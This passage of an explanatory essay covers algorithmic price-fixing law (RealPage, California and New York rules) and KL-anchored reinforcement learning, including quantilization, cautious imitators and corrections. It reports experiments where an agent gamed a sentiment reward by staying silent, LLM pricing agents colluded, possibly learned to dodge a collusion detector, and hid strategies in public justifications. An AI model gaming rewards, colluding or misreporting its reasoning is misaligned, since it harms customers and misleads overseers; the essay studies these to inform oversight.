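RealPage's permitted model predicts how tenants respond to rents rather than copying the rents, so the effect of old data depends on how accurate those predictions are. Suppose the two bakeries both charged about £5.50 last year, and each now has a model of how its customers behaved that year. If each model has correctly learned how its bakery's own price affects customers, prices fall towards £4 in the same steps as under the court-ordered pricing rule described earlier, but each step takes a year instead of a day.

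The result is much worse if the bakeries' prices always rose and fell together in the old data. Whenever one bakery added a pound, so did the other, and each lost only 10 sales instead of the 20 it would have lost by raising its price alone. A model trained only on its own bakery's records would therefore underestimate how much customers react to price and recommend £5.50, the monopoly price. Both bakeries would then keep charging £5.50 and generate more data of the same kind. A ban on using competitors' data wouldn't prevent this, but independent price experiments at each bakery would, because they show how sales change when only one bakery changes its price.

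Whether this happens with rents is an open question. Rents don't move exactly together, and tenants in different cities have different landlords to choose from, so real rent data contain more useful variation than the bakeries' records. The RealPage judgment doesn't require a test, but the government can ask the court for further relief within five years if it decides the terms haven't fully repaired the harm.

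The main argument for the age limit is that it targets the right problem. Daniel Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, argued in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that the danger has always been competitors sharing private information instead of deciding independently, not the mathematics.

Old data also make it hard to punish price cuts. If each bakery learned its rival's price a year late, one that cut its price to £4.40 would earn about £25 a day more for a year. A year-long price war at £4 would then cost it £22.50 a day, too little to deter the cut. A permanent price war could still deter it if the bakeries cared enough about later profits, but the pricing programs described earlier punished cuts only briefly. Geographic limits also make price cuts harder to punish, because one building's rent cut would barely show in statewide data. Consistent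 with this, prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment were lower when one agent couldn't see its rival's.

This is a good argument against collusion that depends on quickly detecting private discounts. It is weaker for advertised rents, which the judgment mostly doesn't restrict, so landlords can still respond to a competitor's advertised cut the same day. It doesn't apply to high prices that don't depend on punishing price cuts, such as those set by the two anchored firms that considered only a single round.

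### California's law on shared algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price. The law covers every industry and does not distinguish between private and public data, or between new and old data. If two bakeries gave the same language model each other's published prices and asked what to charge, both would probably be using a common pricing algorithm.

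Using or distributing a common pricing algorithm breaks California's law only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting a recommended price. The law doesn't define coercion. It also doesn't seem to cover a firm that trains its own agent on the market's price history. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a legislative analysis saying that businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

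The act may matter more for how cases begin. Any complaint under the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, now needs only facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs could therefore reach the stage where they can demand a firm's training data, prompts and logs.

In 2025, California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight alerted petrol sellers to the new rules in *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026*. On 22 June 2026, three California residents sued the pricing-software company Kalibrate and several petrol sellers, including BP, Marathon, Circle K, 7-Eleven and Walmart, in federal court (CSP Daily News). The complaint alleges that the defendants broke both the Cartwright Act and AB 325 by using an AI tool that draws on competing stations' data to coordinate high prices (Stempel, *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart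 sued for allegedly using AI*). It calls the software the "central nervous system for a conspiracy" (quoted in Rico, 2026).

The drivers still have to prove these allegations. High margins at stations that share software, like those Assad and colleagues found in Germany, wouldn't be enough without an agreement or coercion. The case may not test California's easier rule for complaints, because federal courts usually apply their own pleading rules.

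### New York's ban on rent recommendations

New York went further, but only for housing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that does all of the following:

1. It collects "historical or contemporaneous" rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more separate landlords.
2. It analyses the information by computer, for example by training an algorithm on it.
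3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Plaintiffs therefore largely avoid having to prove an agreement, the problem that defeated the original conspiracy claim against the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The law also has no 12-month exception, so a model could comply with RealPage's federal judgment and still violate New York law. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) points out that the ban could cover even old, publicly available rents. But a landlord can still train a model on its own past rents, however high they were.

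RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law before it took effect, arguing that the rule for landlords restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow, according to Multifamily Dive (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the rule for landlords. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. A state can restrict such speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. The court thought RealPage was likely to show that this one didn't, though it called the decision a "close call".

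In October, New York asked the court to reconsider its injunction (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The blocked rule restricts acting on a recommendation. A law that restricted only the data used to train a model might be easier to defend, but this ruling doesn't settle that.

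### Who answers for the model?

Using a model doesn't protect a firm from prosecution. In the same May speech, Glad said that "The model did it" is "the beginning of the next question", not compliance. On this view, intent depends on what people knew when they chose to give a system data and rely on its output, regardless of who or what wrote the pricing rule.

Glad applied this to language models. Most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. If competing firms enter confidential prices into the same model, knowing it will learn from them and advise their rivals, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. Prosecutors would still need to prove an agreement among competitors. Glad said the speech did not preview a charging theory, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* describes the law as unsettled.

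The speech also encourages employees to report their companies. It names the data scientists who choose training inputs as potential whistleblowers, and mentions the department's first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, announced in January 2026. These data scientists could explain why a firm chose a particular price history for its model. But if the firm chose published prices on its own, their testimony wouldn't prove a conspiracy, even if the firm knew the prices were high.

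## Should the anchor be dropped, loosened or corrected?

Correcting the anchor is usually better than dropping or loosening it, if someone has identified the bad norm. An agent with no anchor can exploit mistakes in its reward, and it still starts with the habits of the model it was trained from. Loosening the anchor weakens only the habits that the reward penalises. Corrections can target a particular norm, but researchers have tested most of them only on small models or in simulated markets.

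### What an anchor protects against

An agent overoptimises when it keeps improving its score on a flawed reward while getting worse at what its developers wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in a 2023 experiment, which *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) summarises. One reward function stood for what the developers wanted, and the model was trained on a simpler proxy that agreed with it closely on the original model's usual behaviour. As training moved the model away from the original, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola. On a curve of that shape, a model that moves twice as far from the original as the best point loses everything it had gained.

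More recent results seem more favourable to dropping the reference, though the tests were narrower. Yuan and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 pairs of answers, then had a GPT-4 model compare the trained models' answers with its own. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, adjusted for answer length. The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning to the "base" models, while the "instruct" models came already tuned by their developers.

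| Reference | Llama-3 8B, base | Llama-3 8B, instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (DPO) | 24.3 | 40.9 | 22.6 | 35.1 |
| Updated during training (TR-DPO) | 31.8 | 46.7 | 24.9 | 36.5 |
| None (SimPO) | 30.7 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 38.4 |

The fixed reference came last every time. But these models were trained in a single pass over a fixed set of answers, at a low learning rate, so they had little opportunity to find flaws in a reward. A reinforcement learning agent has far more opportunity because it writes its own answers and gets a score for each. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how they handle length.

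Sometimes no anchor strength prevents both the bad norm and reward exploitation. Suppose the anchor follows a norm 99% of the time, and the norm earns 0.02 less reward than the alternative. By the odds rule, β must fall to about 0.002 before the agent follows the norm only 1% of the time. If the agent exploits the reward whenever β is below 0.01, the developer has to choose between the bad norm and the exploits, unless they can change something other than β.

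### Capping how far a bad act can spread

The KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how common a rare act can become. If the reference does something once in a thousand times and the reward for it is too high by 10β, the optimal anchored policy does it 96% of the time.

Quantilization limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the reference. Taylor investigated it in 2016, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as closely related to KL regularisation. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by reward and keeps the best ones, up to a share *q* of the reference's total probability. It then picks among those in the same proportions as the reference. With *q* at 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely. The one-in-a-thousand act stays at or below 1%, however badly the reward overrates it, and the average harm per decision is at most ten times what the incumbents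 cause.

Sampling from the top 10% of existing behaviour, ranked by reward, protects against rare disasters much better than against common bad norms. A norm followed in 80% of cases can rise to 100% if following it gets a higher reward than the alternatives. If following it gets a lower reward, the 80% norm disappears, because the acceptable alternatives fill the whole top 10%. A 99% norm only falls to 90%, because the alternatives fill just one of the ten percentage points. If the reward is the same either way, the norm stays as common as it was.

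The ceiling also applies to each decision separately, so over ten decisions a particular sequence of actions could become ten billion times as likely, unless the quantilizer ranks whole plans instead of single actions.

### When the imitator is the weak point

A developer rarely has the incumbents' true policy, only a model fitted to records of what they did. Cohen and colleagues prove that an anchor to such a model can fail in new situations even if the people it imitates can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes of concern. They do not assume that these people behave well in general. Because the theorem is about acts that people never commit, it does not address the bad norms they do follow.

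One problem is that an agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitator, and the imitator a small one from real drivers, while the agent's divergence from the drivers is large. Suppose real drivers never turn into a tram tunnel, but an imitator trained on little data from that junction gives the turn a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the turn with the same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the drivers.

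The theorem shows how much an agent can make of such leftover probability. It considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might describe people's behaviour, halving a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the records, and an event that has never happened, such as every traffic light in a city failing at once.
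2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event and afterwards earns nearly as much reward as possible.
3. The second program is only slightly longer, since it needs just a description of the event, a description of the reward and a search for good actions. If that takes 20 more bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first program's.
4. The records can't separate the two programs, because the event isn't in them. The second program keeps its relative weight however many records there are.
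5. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the second program from then on, for a total divergence of about 14 nats.

With β at 0.01, 14 nats add a one-off penalty of 0.14 units of reward, which is trivial if the new behaviour earns more reward every day. The bound also includes a term that depends on the imitator's past predictions, and the size of that term is harder to judge.

Collecting more data barely helps. With more data, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for the same set of outcomes, would make things worse, because only reward-maximising actions would then become more likely, even if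 the reference copied people perfectly.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference for a trained agent, which played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

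With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent, acting as teacher, learned to say nothing. The student stayed silent too, which scored a neutral 0.5, and the pair could fit many silent exchanges into one conversation. The first few silences used up much of the limit, but after that Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used this strategy only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

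A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent therefore probably differed more from real people than from the model of them.

The experiment was small, with three runs at each limit after the researchers discarded one that had learned little, and a silent teacher is rude rather than dangerous. But the result confirms the most important part of the argument for anchoring, that an agent can switch to a simple, inhuman pattern with little divergence from its anchor. It also suggests that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token, because in longer conversations the teacher stayed silent in at least as large a share of its replies even though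 the average was lower.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps every hypothesis about people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person.

Suppose three hypotheses remain about how drivers treat an unfamiliar flashing signal. Drivers stop 60%, 95% or 100% of the time, depending on the hypothesis, and otherwise drive on. The cautious imitator stops with probability 60%, never drives on, and asks for help the other 40% of the time. If one of the three hypotheses is true, the imitator never makes stopping or driving on more likely than real drivers do. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the drivers, and it cannot do anything they would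 never do, except ask for help.

The drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer the requests. These become rare in theory, but nobody can compute this imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models at once, though they hesitate to recommend this approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic.

It also wouldn't help with a well-documented bad norm. If thousands of records show drivers rolling through a stop sign 80% of the time, every plausible hypothesis puts the rate near 80%, so the imitator has almost no reason to ask.

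### Filtering the data or penalising the norm

Two direct corrections are to remove the bad norm from the reference data and to penalise it in the reward. For the best anchored policy, they are the same operation. By the formula for that policy, subtracting *c* from an action's reward has the same effect as deleting all but a fraction

$$e^{-c/\beta}$$

of the action's examples. Deleting nine in ten rolling stops, which took an 80% norm down to 29% in the earlier example, is equivalent to a penalty of 2.3β. Rewriting those nine in ten as full stops works better, leaving only 8%, because it adds good examples as well as removing bad ones. A penalty would have to be 3.8β to match it.

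Each method has a different drawback. Deleting a recording also deletes the weather, the pedestrians and everything else the reference could have learned from it. Rewriting the recording keeps those details, but somebody has to invent what the car behind would have done. A penalty doesn't change the data and also covers acts that never appeared in it, but a detector has to check the agent's behaviour throughout training.

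Each method is limited by the accuracy of its detector. If the detector misses one in ten rolling stops, the agent still rolls through 29% of the time even under an unlimited penalty, and more often if the rolling stops it misses save more time than the ones it catches. If a filter misses the same rolling stops and also deletes one in ten full stops by mistake, the rate is 31%.

There is little direct evidence for filtering training data. Fish and colleagues suspect that antitrust documents encourage collusive pricing. If they do, a developer could leave those documents out, but the researchers didn't test this. Leaving them out could also make a model worse at recognising an illegal agreement.

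### Using the reference only where it helps

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change to DPO, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, for pairs where the reference favours the wrong answer. If *m* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference makes the preferred answer than the rejected one, HyPO replaces *m* in the loss with

$$\max(0,\, m)$$

HyPO treats the reference as neutral whenever the reference disagrees with the raters. In the earlier example, DPO's weight on a pair had dropped to 0.12 although the model still favoured the rejected answer. HyPO gives the same pair a weight of 0.73.

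Switching from DPO to HyPO, with nothing else changed, raised the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. The full method also uses a better reference and requires a wider margin. It beat all three methods in the table above, winning 34.7% and 49.5% of the Llama comparisons and 32.8% and 38.9% of the Mistral ones. Without the better reference and wider margin, it kept about half of its advantage over DPO in the Llama tests. Training took about as long as with DPO.

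When the raters and the reference disagree, HyPO favours the raters' ranking. If the raters mislabel a pair that the reference ranks correctly, HyPO pushes the model towards the mistake harder than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The same would happen with a prejudice that the raters have and the reference lacks, like the name preferences in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment. If the raters and the reference share a bad norm, HyPO leaves the reference's influence in place. The benchmarks measured the general quality of answers, so they don't show how the method affects bias or safety.

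### Replacing the fixed reference

Unlearning research offers a more targeted approach. One common method lowers the probability of unwanted text relative to a frozen copy of the original model. When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so the method pushes equally hard on a word that the model is 90% sure of and on one that it gives only 10%. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, replace the copy's probability with one minus the model's own current probability. Apart from a constant factor, the push on a word with probability *z* is then

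$$\frac{z^k}{z^k + (1-z)^k}$$

where *k* is a scaling constant. With *k* at 2, the push is 0.99 for the 90% word and 0.01 for the 10% word, and it fades as the model forgets.

The researchers used 132 short questions and answers to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the Harry Potter books. Its score on questions about the books fell from 40.0 to 0.7. When they put the frozen copy back and changed nothing else, the score fell only to 21.2. The model's general knowledge score fell from 60.5 to 59.1 with the new method and to 60.2 with the frozen copy.

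Training on the full text of the books did more damage, reducing the general knowledge score to 52.2. Yang and colleagues then added a KL anchor that kept the model close to the original on unrelated text only. The general knowledge score recovered to 59.5, and the score on the books was zero. So an anchor can protect most of a model's behaviour while leaving it free to change one part. But adding the same anchor to several competing methods made them forget less of what they were meant to forget.

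Forgetting a fact is easier than replacing a habit. A model can fail to name a character, but a car at a stop sign has to do something, so training must also supply a good alternative. This method starts from examples of exactly what the developer wants to remove, whereas the periodically reset references described earlier leave a habit in place if the reward doesn't depend on it.

### Retraining a pricing agent's preferences

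In pricing, developers can also try to give a model different goals. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 solved examples of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted the same way.

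Pairs of each version then set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, the second of which mentions that a lower price sells more units.

| Model | Average price, first prompt | Average price, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
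| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both versions charged less than the original, which suggests that a small set of examples unrelated to pricing can shift a pricing habit. But the moral version's low prices don't follow from its stated preferences. A seller that weighs what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should lean towards the monopoly price, and two sellers with exactly these preferences would charge about 1.71 in a single round. The training may have taught the model some looser idea of fairness, or the result may be chance, since Lu and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The moral test also covers only the other seller, not the customers.

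### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Other experiments leave the model alone and change its surroundings. Garra compared three interventions in the same market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs per condition. These are the results with the first prompt:

| Intervention | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
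| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden damages are an explicit penalty on high prices. Each firm has a running total of how much it has charged above the competitive price. Every round, the regulator subtracts part of that total from the firm's profit, and takes a larger part when the market's average price is closer to the monopoly level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and a keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged just 4.7% of profit.

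Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, although its own prices were centred on the old competitive level. With a third seller, the competitive price falls to about 1.38, so the other two ended up below it. But a regulator can't easily create a new competitor, and prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a good target.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested public rules in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. Firms collude by each specialising in one product. A program watched for specialisation and concentration, and firms that crossed its thresholds faced a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing. A fine should deter collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of triggering it is at least as large as the extra profit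 from colluding.

Across six combinations of models, with 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt, and 5.6% with the enforced rules. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the written ban than without it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, however, an anti-collusion instruction lowered the same model's prices almost to cost.

There were 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The detector and the outcome measure relied on the same two signs of collusion. The firms may therefore have partly learned to avoid those signs instead of competing harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change in the firms' behaviour, but the fines contributed to that fall.

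### The best form of oversight depends on the model

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three ways of supervising a pricing agent: logging its prices without intervening, asking it once to revise a price, and vetoing the price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded more to requests for revision, which moved it past that price. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three.

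The agents' notes suggest why. DeepSeek treated the regulator's cap as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just under, and Claude treated it as something it had discovered about the market. A regulator that tested one form of oversight on one model could therefore choose a form that works poorly for the others.

Anto and Vazquez also compared an agent's private notes, its public justifications and a structured form on which it disclosed its behaviour, to see whether any was a reliable record of how it understood the rule. In their public justifications, agents sometimes hid strategies that appeared in their notes, and the notes weren't always clear either. The disclosure form was the best record, but none of the three was reliable. An auditor would do better to test how an agent's prices respond to a rule than to rely on its explanation.

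### Somebody has to find the norm first

All but one of these corrections depend on a judgement about what counts as bad. A filter needs labelled examples, HyPO needs raters who recognise the problem, and unlearning needs a set of text to forget. Garra's damages need a competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but hard to estimate for a real street of bakeries. The cautious imitator is the exception, but it doesn't remove known habits.

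Some norms don't show up in ordinary records. If nobody in the data cuts a price, a developer can't measure how common it is to punish cuts without an experiment that forces cuts, like Tran and Yu's.

Even a visible norm can be hard to measure. A developer needs about 300 independent examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a norm that appears in 1% of cases, and prevalence can differ between situations. An error in the estimate also makes the correction inaccurate. Suppose a developer believes that a norm appears in 80% of cases and sets a penalty of 6β to reduce that to 1%. If the true figure is 99%, the agent will still follow the norm about 20% of the time.

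The people who label the data may also share the norm. Drivers who always roll through a particular stop sign may not label doing so as a violation. Asking the people it harms, such as pedestrians or customers, would catch some of what those labelers overlook.

### When should an agent defer to custom?

If nobody can tell whether a common practice is bad, the case for keeping the anchor is fairly strong. Without it, the reward determines what the agent does, and rewards often leave out the people an agent might harm. Others have also adapted to the practice, so departing from it can cause harm even if the alternative would be better once everybody had switched. And if the agent keeps the practice, the developer can still correct it later, when there is more evidence.

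The argument works best when the people a custom burdens can also change it, as with the merging drivers. The survival of such a custom is some evidence that people can tolerate it. The bakeries' customers can't push back in the same way, and neither can job applicants who never learn why an employer rejected them. In those cases, survival is little evidence that a practice is acceptable, and a developer has more reason to look for harm before copying it.

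Deferring to a custom also means not making it more common, but training can do that despite an anchor if the reward favours the practice. A developer who wants to leave a practice of uncertain merit alone should compare its rate before and after training, and add a small penalty if the rate has risen. The developer should also collect new reference data from time to time, preferably from people rather than from the agents' own output, because customs change and a fixed reference becomes outdated.
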